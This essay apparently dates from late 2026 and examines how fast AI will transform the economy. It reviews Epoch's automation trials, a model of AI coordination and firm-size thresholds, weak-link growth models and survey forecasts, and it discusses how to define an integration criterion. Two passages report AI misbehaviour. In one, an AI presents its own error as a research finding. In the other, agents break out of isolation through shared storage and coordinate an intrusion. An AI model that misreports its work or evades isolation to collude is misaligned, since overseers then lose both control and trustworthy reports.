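*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of those standards on average. That was a failure, because an employee who submitted the same work would have had to revise all of it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when asked for one in Epoch's style, although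 it had plenty of examples to follow.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

Epoch is a small organisation whose staff know AI well and were trying to use it, so resistance to change is unlikely to explain these failures. Mistaking one's own error for a discovery is plainly a failure of capability. Failures that involve missing context are harder to classify. A model that does not know why Epoch prefers simple charts might do better if someone had written down the reasons, and writing them down is integration work. But the models already had the examples that a new designer would have learned from.

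The most useful detail is that Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting exercise from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step, having started within months of AI becoming able to do it, and did not have to redesign the office. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with other tasks, and they expect a large economic effect once AI passes the human standard on enough of them.

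That is plausible for Epoch, but less so where someone outside the organisation has to agree. A chart is also about the easiest thing to hand over to a model, because anyone can see at a glance whether it is right. If a model gets 95% of a hospital's scan reports right but doesn't flag which 5% are wrong, a radiologist still has to read all of them. The hospital saves little until the error rate is low enough, or the warnings good enough, for the radiologist to stop checking every report.

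### Forecasters underestimated both

*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), by Benjamin Todd, scores 18 months of predictions and finds that most forecasters expected too little commercial success from AI. If institutions absorb AI slowly, forecasters who ignored this should have expected too much. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and only the leaders of AI companies predicted slightly too much.

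Capability surprised people even more. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

Revenue is good evidence that customers are willing to pay for AI, which counts against the idea that slow institutions keep AI from being sold at all, but it is poor evidence of how much more those customers produce. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. AI companies could therefore grow a great deal while their customers' output grows modestly. Some of the spending may also be an investment in new ways of working that raises output later, as in the productivity J-curve.

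Much of AI's value so far has neither shown up as revenue nor depended on institutions. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year in benefits from AI beyond what they paid for it, up from $112 billion in early 2025. These benefits didn't require any hospital or bank to reorganise, but at a little over half a percent of US GDP, they are far from a transformation. The AI Index finds the evidence on economy-wide productivity early and mixed.

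### Is the dispute really about history?

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) doubt that data of this kind can settle much. They argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who do not disagree mainly about how technology changes over time, and only secondarily about the technology itself. AI experts therefore have less authority on the question than governments tend to assume.

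The expectation of transformation goes back more than a century. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal use kept doubling and derived a general "Law of Acceleration" from this. He later applied the law to thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has a more careful version. He accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but thinks the next one always takes over and climbs faster, so the overall curve keeps steepening.

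People's views of history shape how they interpret the current evidence. Someone who compares AI to electricity will read the 20% rise in releases as the start of a long reorganisation, while Kurzweil's readers will see a bottleneck that the next model is about to remove. Both can accept every number that Demirer and colleagues report, because they disagree about what comes next.

But Fisher and Severini were writing in January 2025 about the very broad question of whether AI will transform society at all. Whether output rises soon after a model release is a much narrower question, and people with opposite views of history can agree on how to check it. Historical analogies can also be checked. Fiszbein and colleagues, for example, found that electrified factories gained productivity sooner than the usual account of electricity suggests. Beliefs about history will matter most for questions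 where there is nothing yet to measure, such as how courts will respond to an AI that is better than most lawyers.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Freelance work offers a fairly clean test because clients have almost nothing to reorganise; they only send a brief and receive a file. If capability is what matters, prices and earnings should fall first in the kinds of project where AI scores best on the Remote Labor Index, and within months of a jump in the score. If they hardly move while AI can do most of the projects, something other than capability must be keeping clients from using it.

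Inside companies, the two explanations are harder to pull apart because firms tend to change their models and their procedures at the same time. An insurer could vary them separately. It might assign its claims teams at random to the old procedure or a redesigned one, and to an older or a newer model, and count the claims each team settles in a week. Suppose the results were these:

| | Older model | Newer model |
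|---|---|---|
| Old procedure | 100 | 110 |
| Redesigned procedure | 115 | 180 |

The newer model adds 10 claims under the old procedure and 65 under the redesigned one, so most of its value depends on the redesign. If capability were enough, it would add about as many under both procedures. The comparison of old and new code by He and colleagues is close to this test, but newer code also uses more modern technology, which AI may handle better. They too call for comparisons across firms, or rollouts that reach different groups at different times.

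An insurer would be reluctant to keep half its teams on a worse model for long. Three major models came out between September 2025 and February 2026, so the older model might be obsolete before the redesign was finished. The insurer could instead assign only the procedures at random and give every team each new model on the day it came out. Each release would then test again whether the redesigned teams gained more from a new model than the other teams did.

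## Is there a sharp point at which organisations change?

A threshold is informative only if the world behaves differently on either side of it. The insurer's experiment could show that redesigned teams gain more from each new model, but if the gains just keep accumulating, nobody could say which release transformed the company. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, presents an economic model that does contain a sharp threshold. In the model, a small improvement in AI could put every human firm in a market out of business at once. In the paper's main example, AI systems get better at working together, which a test of a single system cannot measure.

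### Competence and coordination

Firms in the model can hire people, rent copies of an AI, or do both. Each person or copy has a level of competence, or skill at the work itself, which raises output by the same proportion in small and large firms. Each also has a level of coordination, or ability to work with others, which determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows. Coordination includes explaining tasks clearly and handing over work without losing details.

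The illustrative economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, a writer has the reverse scores, and a coordinator scores 1 at both. The firms need both skills, so Imas and colleagues calculate a firm's competence, L, from its workers' average scores in a way that penalises a weak spot:

L = 2 ÷ (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5. The paper's term for this is "mosaic intelligence". An AI that scored 3 at each skill would be more competent than any one person in this economy but less competent than a balanced team.

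For a firm with m workers and average coordination c,

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing work, which rises quickly in small firms and then levels off. The last term combines workers' gain from building on their colleagues' output with their loss from spreading their attention over more colleagues. If c is below 1, the loss is greater.

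Growth therefore helps a firm at first and hurts it later. Near size m, one more worker raises output per worker by a proportion of about 1.75/(1 + m)² through finer division of labour, and lowers it by about (1 − c)/(1 + m) through harder coordination. The two effects balance at

best size = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

Competence does not appear in this formula. A firm with better coders produces more, but its best size stays the same. Better coordination makes a great difference to size:

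| Coordination (c) | Best size | Output per worker at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 × L |
| 0.95 | 34 | 4.6 × L |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 × L |

At c = 1 the formula divides by zero, and there is no longer a limit on size. Output per worker rises with size towards a ceiling of about 5.8 × L. When c is above 1, output per worker rises with size without any ceiling.

The table also shows that firm size changes much more than productivity. Between c = 0.95 and c = 0.99, the best size grows fivefold, but output per worker rises by only 18%. Even past the threshold, productivity rises slowly with firm size. At c = 1.05, a firm of a thousand copies produces about 8.1 × L per copy, and a firm of a million produces about 11.5 × L. An economist looking only at productivity could easily miss a change that would be obvious from firm sizes.

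The specialists in the example have a coordination score of 0.75 and the coordinators 0.97. A coordinator working alone would be the least productive person in the economy and would earn 0.70. In a team with six specialists she earns 2.41, because she makes all of them more productive.

Imas and colleagues argue that people stay below 1 because their attention is limited, much of their knowledge is hard to put into words, and employees have their own careers to consider. Copies of one AI might escape these limits, since they can pass on an entire codebase or chain of reasoning intact and can all pursue the same objective, but whether they will is an empirical question.

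### Four kinds of AI

Firms can run any number of copies of the AI at a cost of 1 each. They sell either in a large market with almost unlimited demand or in a niche market with demand for at most 200 units. People who stay out of these firms get 0.25 from other sources.

| Kind of AI | Skill at the tasks | Coordination | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least the average for people working alone, but not above the best person on every task | At least the human average of 0.78, but below 1 | AI firms have about seven copies. Everyone keeps a job, but specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90. |
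| Supercompetent AI | Above every person | 1 or below | AI firms still have about seven copies. Everyone keeps a job, but specialists earn 0.39 and coordinators 0.48. |
| Supercooperative AI | Not above the best person on every task | Above 1 | One giant AI firm takes over the large market. Specialists keep their jobs, but about half of the coordinators' work disappears. |
| Artificial superintelligence | Above every person | Above 1 and above every person | One giant AI firm takes over the large market. Specialists still work in the niche, but both coordinators lose their jobs. |

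Crossing c = 1 changes who supplies the large market, but it does not cause mass unemployment here. All twelve specialists work in every row, partly because they will accept very low pay. Their wages collapse under supercompetent AI while the size of AI firms stays the same, so a criterion based on firm size would miss the collapse. The last row describes AI only just past the threshold, and the paper leaves open what happens to employment if superintelligence improves further.

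### Gradual and sudden replacement

Imas and colleagues next track how employment changes as AI improves. They raise the income available outside these firms from 0.25 to 1, which equals the cost of an AI copy. This change makes people much easier to displace.

On the gradual path, the AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its score on both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4. One mixed firm serves the niche market with 11 workers, including 4.58 human specialists at the start (the model allows fractions of a worker). The specialists make the firm more competent but worsen its coordination. As the AI gets better at the tasks, the specialists contribute less and the firm employs fewer of them. It employs 2.39 at an AI score of 3.15 and none at about 3.30, with no abrupt change when the last one leaves. The path starts after AI has already driven human-only firms out of the niche and left most of the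 twelve specialists without work.

On the sudden path, the AI scores 4 at both tasks throughout, while its coordination rises from 0.80 to 1.04. At the start, all twelve specialists work in balanced firms of six and produce 13.8 units each. An AI firm is less competent, but better coordination lets it grow and divide the work more finely. When coordination reaches about 0.85, the firm's best size is 11 copies, and each copy also produces 13.8 units. A copy costs as much as a person, so with any further improvement AI firms can undercut the human ones, and specialist employment drops from twelve to zero.

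That jump comes well before c = 1, where the limit on firm size disappears. The example therefore has one sharp point for jobs and another for firm size, so a forecaster who predicts an organisational threshold would have to say which one.

On the sudden path, integration, measured by how many people work with AI, falls just before the jump, which is the most abrupt change in the example. Specialists start out working alongside AI in mixed firms, then move into human-only firms as the threshold approaches, with no loss of jobs. The jump happens because AI firms replace human organisations, much as in Patel's argument about fully automated firms, and no human organisation has to finish integrating AI first. The threshold is a capability that shows only when many copies of an AI work together in an organisation.

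Whether the change is gradual does not depend only on which ability improves. In another of the paper's examples, the AI's coordination stays at 0.9999 and only its competence rises. Human employment still disappears at a single point, when the AI's competence reaches about 1.08, slightly below the human level of 1.1.

Whether organisations change gradually or sharply depends on whether people and AI do better together or apart. Suppose all-human and all-AI firms each produce 10 units per worker, at the same cost. If half-and-half firms produce 12, because people and AI have complementary skills, firms will mix them and adjust the proportions as AI improves. If half-and-half firms produce only 9, people and AI will work in separate firms, and a slight cost advantage will decide which firms survive. This can happen when one side coordinates better and the other has little to offer in return.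 Improvements in AI coordination can also move firms from the first pattern to the second, so unemployment might rise gradually for a while and then jump.

### What the jump depends on

Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are "not empirical forecasts", and they describe their output formula as "a little 'ad hoc'". The general results rest on weaker assumptions, but the figures of 0.85 and 174 depend on that formula. They also checked the sudden path numerically at 47 points and the gradual path at only four.

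The drop from twelve to zero is sharp largely because everyone has the same alternative income. If some specialists were willing to work for 0.9 instead of 1, setting the costs equal again shows that their firms could survive until c reached about 0.89. Firms whose specialists would work for 0.8 could last until about 0.93. With a wide enough spread of alternative incomes, the drop would be gradual.

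The sharp change also depends on assuming unlimited AI at a constant price. If thousands of new AI firms drove up the price of chips, each further entrant would gain less, and human firms would shrink instead of all vanishing at once. The giant firm is equally idealised because, according to the paper, regulation, competition among AI suppliers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent one firm from taking everything. In a related example, human wages fall abruptly at c = 1, but this is shown to be a true jump only for an infinitely large market.

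The model also leaves out time. It compares the economy at one level of capability with the economy at the next, and assumes that the cheapest arrangement is already in place at each level. A drop that looks instantaneous when plotted against coordination could take fifteen years if entrants had to build a reputation, obtain licences and persuade customers to leave firms they had used for decades. Like Patel's argument, the model does not extend to courts and tax offices.

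The jump depends on these assumptions, so it is less likely to occur in its pure form. Relaxing any of them makes the replacement more gradual, but complete integration still isn't a meaningful threshold, because nothing special happens when the last human firm finishes adopting AI.

### How well AI agents work together

AI agents seem well short of c = 1. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord that a team's output grows in proportion to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. In a large firm, that power plays the same role as c. Doubling the team would raise output by 40–60%, and the best size under the example's formula would be between two and five copies.

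That probably understates the value of teams, because it ignores the time they save by working in parallel. Ord has also accepted a criticism of the alternative he considered, a single agent that reasons for longer. The usual estimates of its performance only cover reasoning that fits in the agent's context window, and it may do worse than they imply when its reasoning runs longer.

Several experiments find the rise and fall that the formula predicts. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that output per agent increases with team size and then declines, and that restricting who communicates with whom helps. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the amount of text agents process grows with the square of their number. The accuracy of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1, on logical reasoning fell by 27% as the team grew from one agent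 to eight.

Extra agents may also fail to help a team because they only repeat one another. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Bertalanič and Fortuna propose detecting this with a small pilot that estimates how many of a team's agents supply independent evidence. If a parameter they call β is close to zero, the team has a hard ceiling however many agents join, whereas a positive β means that larger teams continue to gain new information.

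Whether a team of AI agents outperforms a single agent depends on the task. In Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, teams did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can study revenue and costs separately, but 70% worse on a planning task whose steps had to be done in order. *Language model teams as distributed systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that the structure of the task determines how teams scale, according to laws that computer scientists already use for networks of machines.

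If c depends on the work as well as the AI, an insurance analyst's job might cross the threshold years before a construction planner's, even if both used the same model. Industries could then change abruptly, but at different times, with no single date on which organisations in general changed.

The AI model matters as well. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a team from 10 agents to 20 raised total output by 82% with OpenAI's o3-mini, but with DeepSeek-R1, output fell slightly and a measure of efficiency dropped from 90% to 20%. A Stanford study covered in The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* gave teams and single agents equal computing power on reasoning problems, and the single agent almost always did at least as well. The study used models no newer than Gemini 2.5, and single agents have since improved a great deal,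 so these results are weak evidence of how teams built from the best models of late 2026 would compare with single agents.

More recent accounts still describe coordination as a weakness. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) explains that agents cooperate efficiently when one uses another as a tool, with a defined request and result, but struggle as lasting peers with no clear hierarchy. The company expects some institutions to combine people and AI, and others to become agent-only where agents are faster or cheaper. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Wilson Lin describes how a swarm at the programming company Cursor built a web browser from scratch, which worked as a proof of concept but was far from polished. In September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to agents working together,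 according to Imas and colleagues.

They also count July's break-in at Hugging Face as a coordination failure. Agents meant to be isolated from one another found a shared storage area, turned it into a message board, exchanged 70,000 messages and organised an intrusion involving 700 of them. It was certainly a failure for OpenAI, and false beliefs about the test spread among the agents, but organising 700 participants without a manager also takes considerable coordination. The episode suggests that agents may be good at working together but less good at directing that work towards what people asked for, which a firm also needs.

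Data on companies loosely fit the picture of AI that is competent but coordinates poorly. The paper cites research finding that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than similar firms and have flatter hierarchies. On freelance platforms, where workers need little coordination, both the volume of work and earnings fell after capable AI appeared. That fall could be an early case of AI replacing human producers from outside, but it could equally be ordinary automation by clients. Neither finding shows a sharp change in how organisations work.

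### Weak links and the growth of the whole economy

An abrupt change in one industry need not speed up the economy much. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so the scarcest hold back the rest. It is the logic of the insurer's slow claims applied to a whole country. If AI makes some tasks unlimited and free, output grows by a factor of

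(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of spending that goes on those tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Unlimited cognitive work, at a third of the economy, would raise it by less than a fifth.

As with Amdahl's law, the gains are concentrated near full automation. The same formula gives an increase of 3.6 times if AI takes over tasks worth 95% of spending, 7.2 times at 99%, and an unlimited increase at 100%. This supports a completion threshold better than anything in the history of electricity does. But the threshold is for automating tasks, as in Garfinkel's benchmark, and AI-only firms could reach it without any existing institution rebuilding itself.

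Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might unfold. If AI continues the pattern of the American private sector since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth nears 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, incomes then become infinite before 2060, at which point the model no longer describes a real economy.

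In the slower scenario, an economy where people remain essential for 3% of tasks looks the same for 75 years as one where they are essential for none. Growth then explodes in the fully automated economy, while in the other it eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. Whether automation can be completed determines the outcome, but it would be almost impossible to tell from growth figures beforehand which outcome was coming.

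There is a sharp threshold in the mathematics here too. Suppose the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Long-run growth is then

growth = Φ × n ÷ (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly new ideas and automation reinforce each other. With n at 1% and Φ at 0.95, the economy heads for growth of 19% a year. At Φ = 1 the formula divides by zero, like the one for the best firm size, and above 1 growth accelerates without limit. In the computer scenario Φ is about 2, far past the threshold, and the explosion still takes some 40 years because the weak links give way slowly. A sharp point in an equation can be a very gradual event in the world.

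These results rest on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked an AI research tool to list the tasks in each sector and judge when machines had taken them over, an exercise they call a "heroic measurement". They find that machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The results depend just as much on σ. If it is 0.75 instead of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would multiply output by 3.4.

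Coey (2026), in *Why economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks belief in weak links explains much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly from automation arriving sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

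The economist Phil Trammell made a different objection on Epoch AI's podcast. He doubts that work divides neatly into tasks that AI can take over one at a time. His example came from Pamela Mishkin, then at OpenAI, who had to send him an email and then discuss it with him on a call. An AI could have written the email faster, but she would have had to learn its wording before the call, so it was quicker to write it herself. She would have kept doing both tasks until AI could also handle the call, and then AI would have taken over both at once.

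If much work is like this, the effects of AI will arrive later and more suddenly than you would expect from counting automated tasks. The jump could also happen inside an existing firm, without any AI competitor. Trammell adds that a much larger AI might do an entire team's work within one system, so nothing would have to pass between agents. It could then gain the advantages of a large organisation even if separate agents never learned to cooperate well.

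The abrupt and gradual models conflict less than they seem to. Imas and colleagues show that their abrupt model reduces to a standard task model when a firm's size doesn't affect its productivity. The jump in their model comes from the effects of firm size, which Jones and Tonetti leave out, while the slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's model comes from links between industries, which Imas and colleagues mostly leave out. For example, AI firms could replace every human-run insurer in a year while national output barely changed, because people would still need builders and nurses.

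National growth would look smooth if industries crossed their thresholds in different decades. But many industries will rent the same few AI models, so one release could push several past their thresholds together. Electric motors could not do this because they spread gradually from factory to factory. Even then, the remaining weak links would limit the gain in output, but they would not limit the damage in the same way. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that breaking a single link can be very costly, so an AI that excelled only at software could do serious harm by helping someone attack the financial system, long before it could speed up growth across the whole economy.

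## What a well-defined transition criterion must specify

An attack on the financial system, the replacement of every human-run insurer and a doubling of national output could happen decades apart, and a forecaster might call any of them the transition. Suppose two forecasters bet on whether AI will be completely integrated into the American economy by 2040. They need terms that will let them agree afterwards on who won, even if they disagree about AI now. The loser could use any vague term as an excuse not to pay, so listing the possible excuses is a good way to find what a criterion must specify.

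### How far wording moves a forecast

Sarma and colleagues compare two dates, 2047 and 2116, from an October 2023 survey for the research group AI Impacts, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace and colleagues got the 2047 date by asking 1,714 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the 2116 date by asking 774 researchers when machines could be built to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply.

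An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If the questions are taken literally, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by treating the question about occupations as one about deployment, but the instructions for both questions were "Think feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have had adoption in mind anyway, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest in the preprint of the same paper.

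The order of the questions could also have mattered. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents considered four specific occupations, including surgeon, and then named one they expected to be among the last automated. This drew their attention to the hardest case, while the question about tasks did not. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, but it exceeded 60 years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so one unusual sample cannot be the cause.

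The answer format also affected the forecasts. Respondents who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines that could do every task put it 17 years away. For those who instead gave probabilities for fixed years, the 50% date was 34 years away.

Analysts then have to combine the answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) pooled the questions about tasks and occupations and took the median of the respondents' probabilities, whereas Grace and colleagues had taken the mean. He got a 50% date of 2073, though he has little confidence that the median is better than the mean. He also finds that the press and other writers have reported the 2047 date far more often than the 2116 one, so their readers could easily think that researchers had given a single answer.

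No newer edition seems to have replaced these figures. In a July 2025 reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Katja Grace wrote that results from a 2024 round "should be out soon". In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. The dates forecast in that survey are now better evidence of how wording affects answers than of when AI will reach either milestone.

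More recent dates come from a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median year for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, from a survey in April and May 2026. The similarity to the 2047 date from 2023 is a coincidence of numbers. The panel's definition leaves out physical work, which should make AGI easier to reach, and its dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert puts the chance of that at 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly

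0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

Even odds come somewhat later, between 2050 and 2065.

The same panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that compares technologies by their importance to society. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be at least comparable to agriculture (24% for comparable and 11% for more important). Yet their median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the difference may come from comparing averages with medians. If the rest is real, many experts think AI could change society as much as farming did without first meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

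### Which systems and institutions count

The two forecasters first have to agree on what AI is. An insurer might have a payroll program that has followed the same fixed rules since 1995. If the supplier starts selling it as AI, the insurer will look more integrated with AI even though nobody's work has changed. A definition written in advance, such as one that covers only systems that learned their task from data, would prevent this.

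The criterion must also list the institutions it covers. Without a list, a forecaster who bet against integration can always find a museum that still uses paper records, and a forecaster who bet on it can reply that museums are unimportant. The list should include rules for replacements. If an AI-run company takes an old insurer's customers, its processes should count in place of the insurer's. Work that stops and is not replaced should stay in the total and count as not integrated, so that a catastrophe that closed every office could not satisfy the criterion.

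### The variable and its unit

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments choose concrete triggers for revising their plans, such as AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Whether Anthropic had reached that level in August 2026 depends on what "substantially" means. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the company used a scale designed by Epoch AI to report that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work and at least "collaborates" in more than 90%. A government would therefore already have had to revise its plans if it counted collaboration as substantial automation, but not if it required AI to lead the work.

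The criterion must also specify a unit. In the US Census Bureau's survey, AI use looks much rarer if one counts firms instead of the people they employ. Working hours are a better unit because they put a clinic, a bank and a ministry on the same scale. AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AI's share of American working hours to rise from 4.1% to 18% by 2030. AIgazine calls these hours "AI-assisted" in the headline, but writes in the article that AI will "handle" them. These descriptions differ because a doctor who asks a chatbot one question during a consultation is assisted by AI but still handles the patient herself.

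Another problem with using hours is that they disappear when automation succeeds. Suppose an insurer has 60 people in claims, where all the work runs through AI, and 40 in sales, where none does. Its integrated share is 60%. If AI then takes over claims entirely and the 60 leave, the only remaining hours are in sales, and the share falls to zero. The forecasters can avoid this by weighting each process by the hours people worked in it in a base year, such as 2026. Davidson's measure of capability uses earnings in 2020 for a similar purpose.

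### How to combine the sectors

Now suppose that the bet covers four sectors, each weighted by its share of working hours in the base year, and that the forecasters agree on every measurement.

| Sector | Weight | Hours in processes that run through AI by default |
|---|---|---|
| Offices and finance | 0.4 | 95% |
| Factories and transport | 0.3 | 90% |
| Health care | 0.2 | 70% |
| Courts and government | 0.1 | 20% |

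The weighted mean is

0.4 × 95% + 0.3 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 81%

The weighted harmonic mean, which gives more influence to low values, is

1 ÷ (0.4/0.95 + 0.3/0.90 + 0.2/0.70 + 0.1/0.20) ≈ 65%

The minimum is 20%. If the threshold is 80%, the economy passes by the weighted mean but fails by the other two formulas, so both forecasters could claim to have won even if they agreed on every fact about AI in 2040.

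Each formula makes an assumption about how sectors depend on one another. The weighted mean assumes that they work in parallel, so a bank's progress can make up for a court's lack of it. The minimum assumes that the slowest sector holds back the whole economy. The weighted mean is easy to interpret as the share of base-year hours in processes that run through AI, here 81%.

A driver who covers 40% of the distance at 95 kilometres an hour, 30% at 90, 20% at 70 and the last 10% at 20 averages only 65 kilometres an hour, because the slow stretch takes up so much of the time. This average is the harmonic mean, which suits work that has to pass through every sector in turn. In economics, it corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for tasks would lower the result from 65 to 48, although nobody has shown that their figure applies to whole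 sectors.

The choice of mean also affects what a government would do to pass. Raising courts and government from 20% to 40% adds two points to the weighted mean, as does raising offices and finance from 95% to 100%. But the first change raises the harmonic mean by about 13 points and the second by less than one. The weights are also debatable. If each sector counted equally, the ordinary mean would be 69%, and the economy would fail by that formula too.

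Many definitions are met only when the slowest case meets them, which readers could miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform strong professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation where AI falls short can keep the definition from being met indefinitely. A single institution that hasn't integrated AI can do the same for "complete integration".

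### The threshold and the reason for it

A transition criterion should specify an exact share of tasks rather than "nearly all", because a few percentage points near the top can take as long to automate as everything before them. In the 2018 survey behind *Forecasting Transformative AI*, the median respondent saw a 50% chance that AI would be able to automate 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years, and a 50% chance that it would be able to automate 99% within 50 years.

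A criterion should therefore give the reason for its threshold. A regulator might choose a level that leaves enough time to respond, and an insurer might choose the level at which it can stop accepting paper. Often there will be no such reason, and forecasters would then do better to estimate dates for several levels, such as 60%, 80% and 95%, and publish them all. Anyone who later finds a reason to care about one level can use the forecast for it.

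### Cost, reliability and supervision

Cost conditions can account for most of the difference between an optimistic forecast and a pessimistic one. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* multiplies ten probabilities to reach 0.4%, whereas the judges of the contest it entered had given figures from about 10% to 45%. One of the ten is a 16% chance that running the AI will cost less than $25 for the equivalent of an hour of human work. Two others are a 60% chance of cheap, capable robots and a 46% chance of enough chips and power. A forecaster who cared only about whether AI could learn the work, at any price and without a body, could remove all three:

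0.4% ÷ (0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46) ≈ 9%

This calculation is rough because the essay's later probabilities assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. Still, dropping these conditions moves the estimate most of the way to the most pessimistic judge's, even if no one's view of the software changes.

Reliability is harder to reduce to one number, because an AI that flags its doubtful cases may be more useful than a more accurate one that gives no warning. The simplest workable rule is probably that the whole process, including any human checks, must produce at most as many serious errors as people did in the base year.

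The criterion must specify how much human checking it allows, because checking can turn back into doing the work. At the software company that ordered its programmers to double their output, people still reviewed 68% of changes at the end of the study. Its programming would count as running through AI if the criterion allowed that much review, but not if it required most of AI's work to go through unread. The criterion should allow some checking, since a well-run hospital will always have doctors reread some scans. The forecasters could let people check up to a fifth of cases, an arbitrary limit that would still separate auditing a process from repeating it.

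### Attribution and duration

A small country that starts exporting oil can grow by 30% in a year without AI, so a growth criterion needs a rule for attributing growth to AI. Anthropic's test for accelerated research includes an attribution rule, but requires only that automation *plausibly* account for a substantial part of the speed-up. A stricter rule would specify the comparison in advance. For example, it might compare industries that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late, and count only the difference in their growth.

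An integration criterion has less trouble here, because the judge only has to count the processes that use AI. The difficulty returns if a forecaster also claims that integration *caused* a transformation, since that claim needs its own evidence.

The criterion must also specify how long the required level of integration has to last. An insurer that hands its claims to AI in March and goes back to human assessors in April should not count for the whole year. Requiring the same result in two annual surveys would exclude most short-lived experiments. Forecasters must then decide which year to record, since an economy that first passes in 2039 cannot be confirmed until 2040. A longer period makes the result more reliable but delays it, which makes it less useful to anyone who has to act on it.

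### Who decides

For years, the business arrangements between OpenAI and Microsoft included an undefined milestone, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Under the AGI clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. OpenAI would therefore have gained from announcing AGI early, and Microsoft from disputing the announcement.

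OpenAI's published definition of AGI was too loose to settle a dispute over whether AGI had been achieved. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a profit criterion instead. OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The amount was definite, but the companies could still have argued over whether a system that had not yet earned the money was able to earn it.

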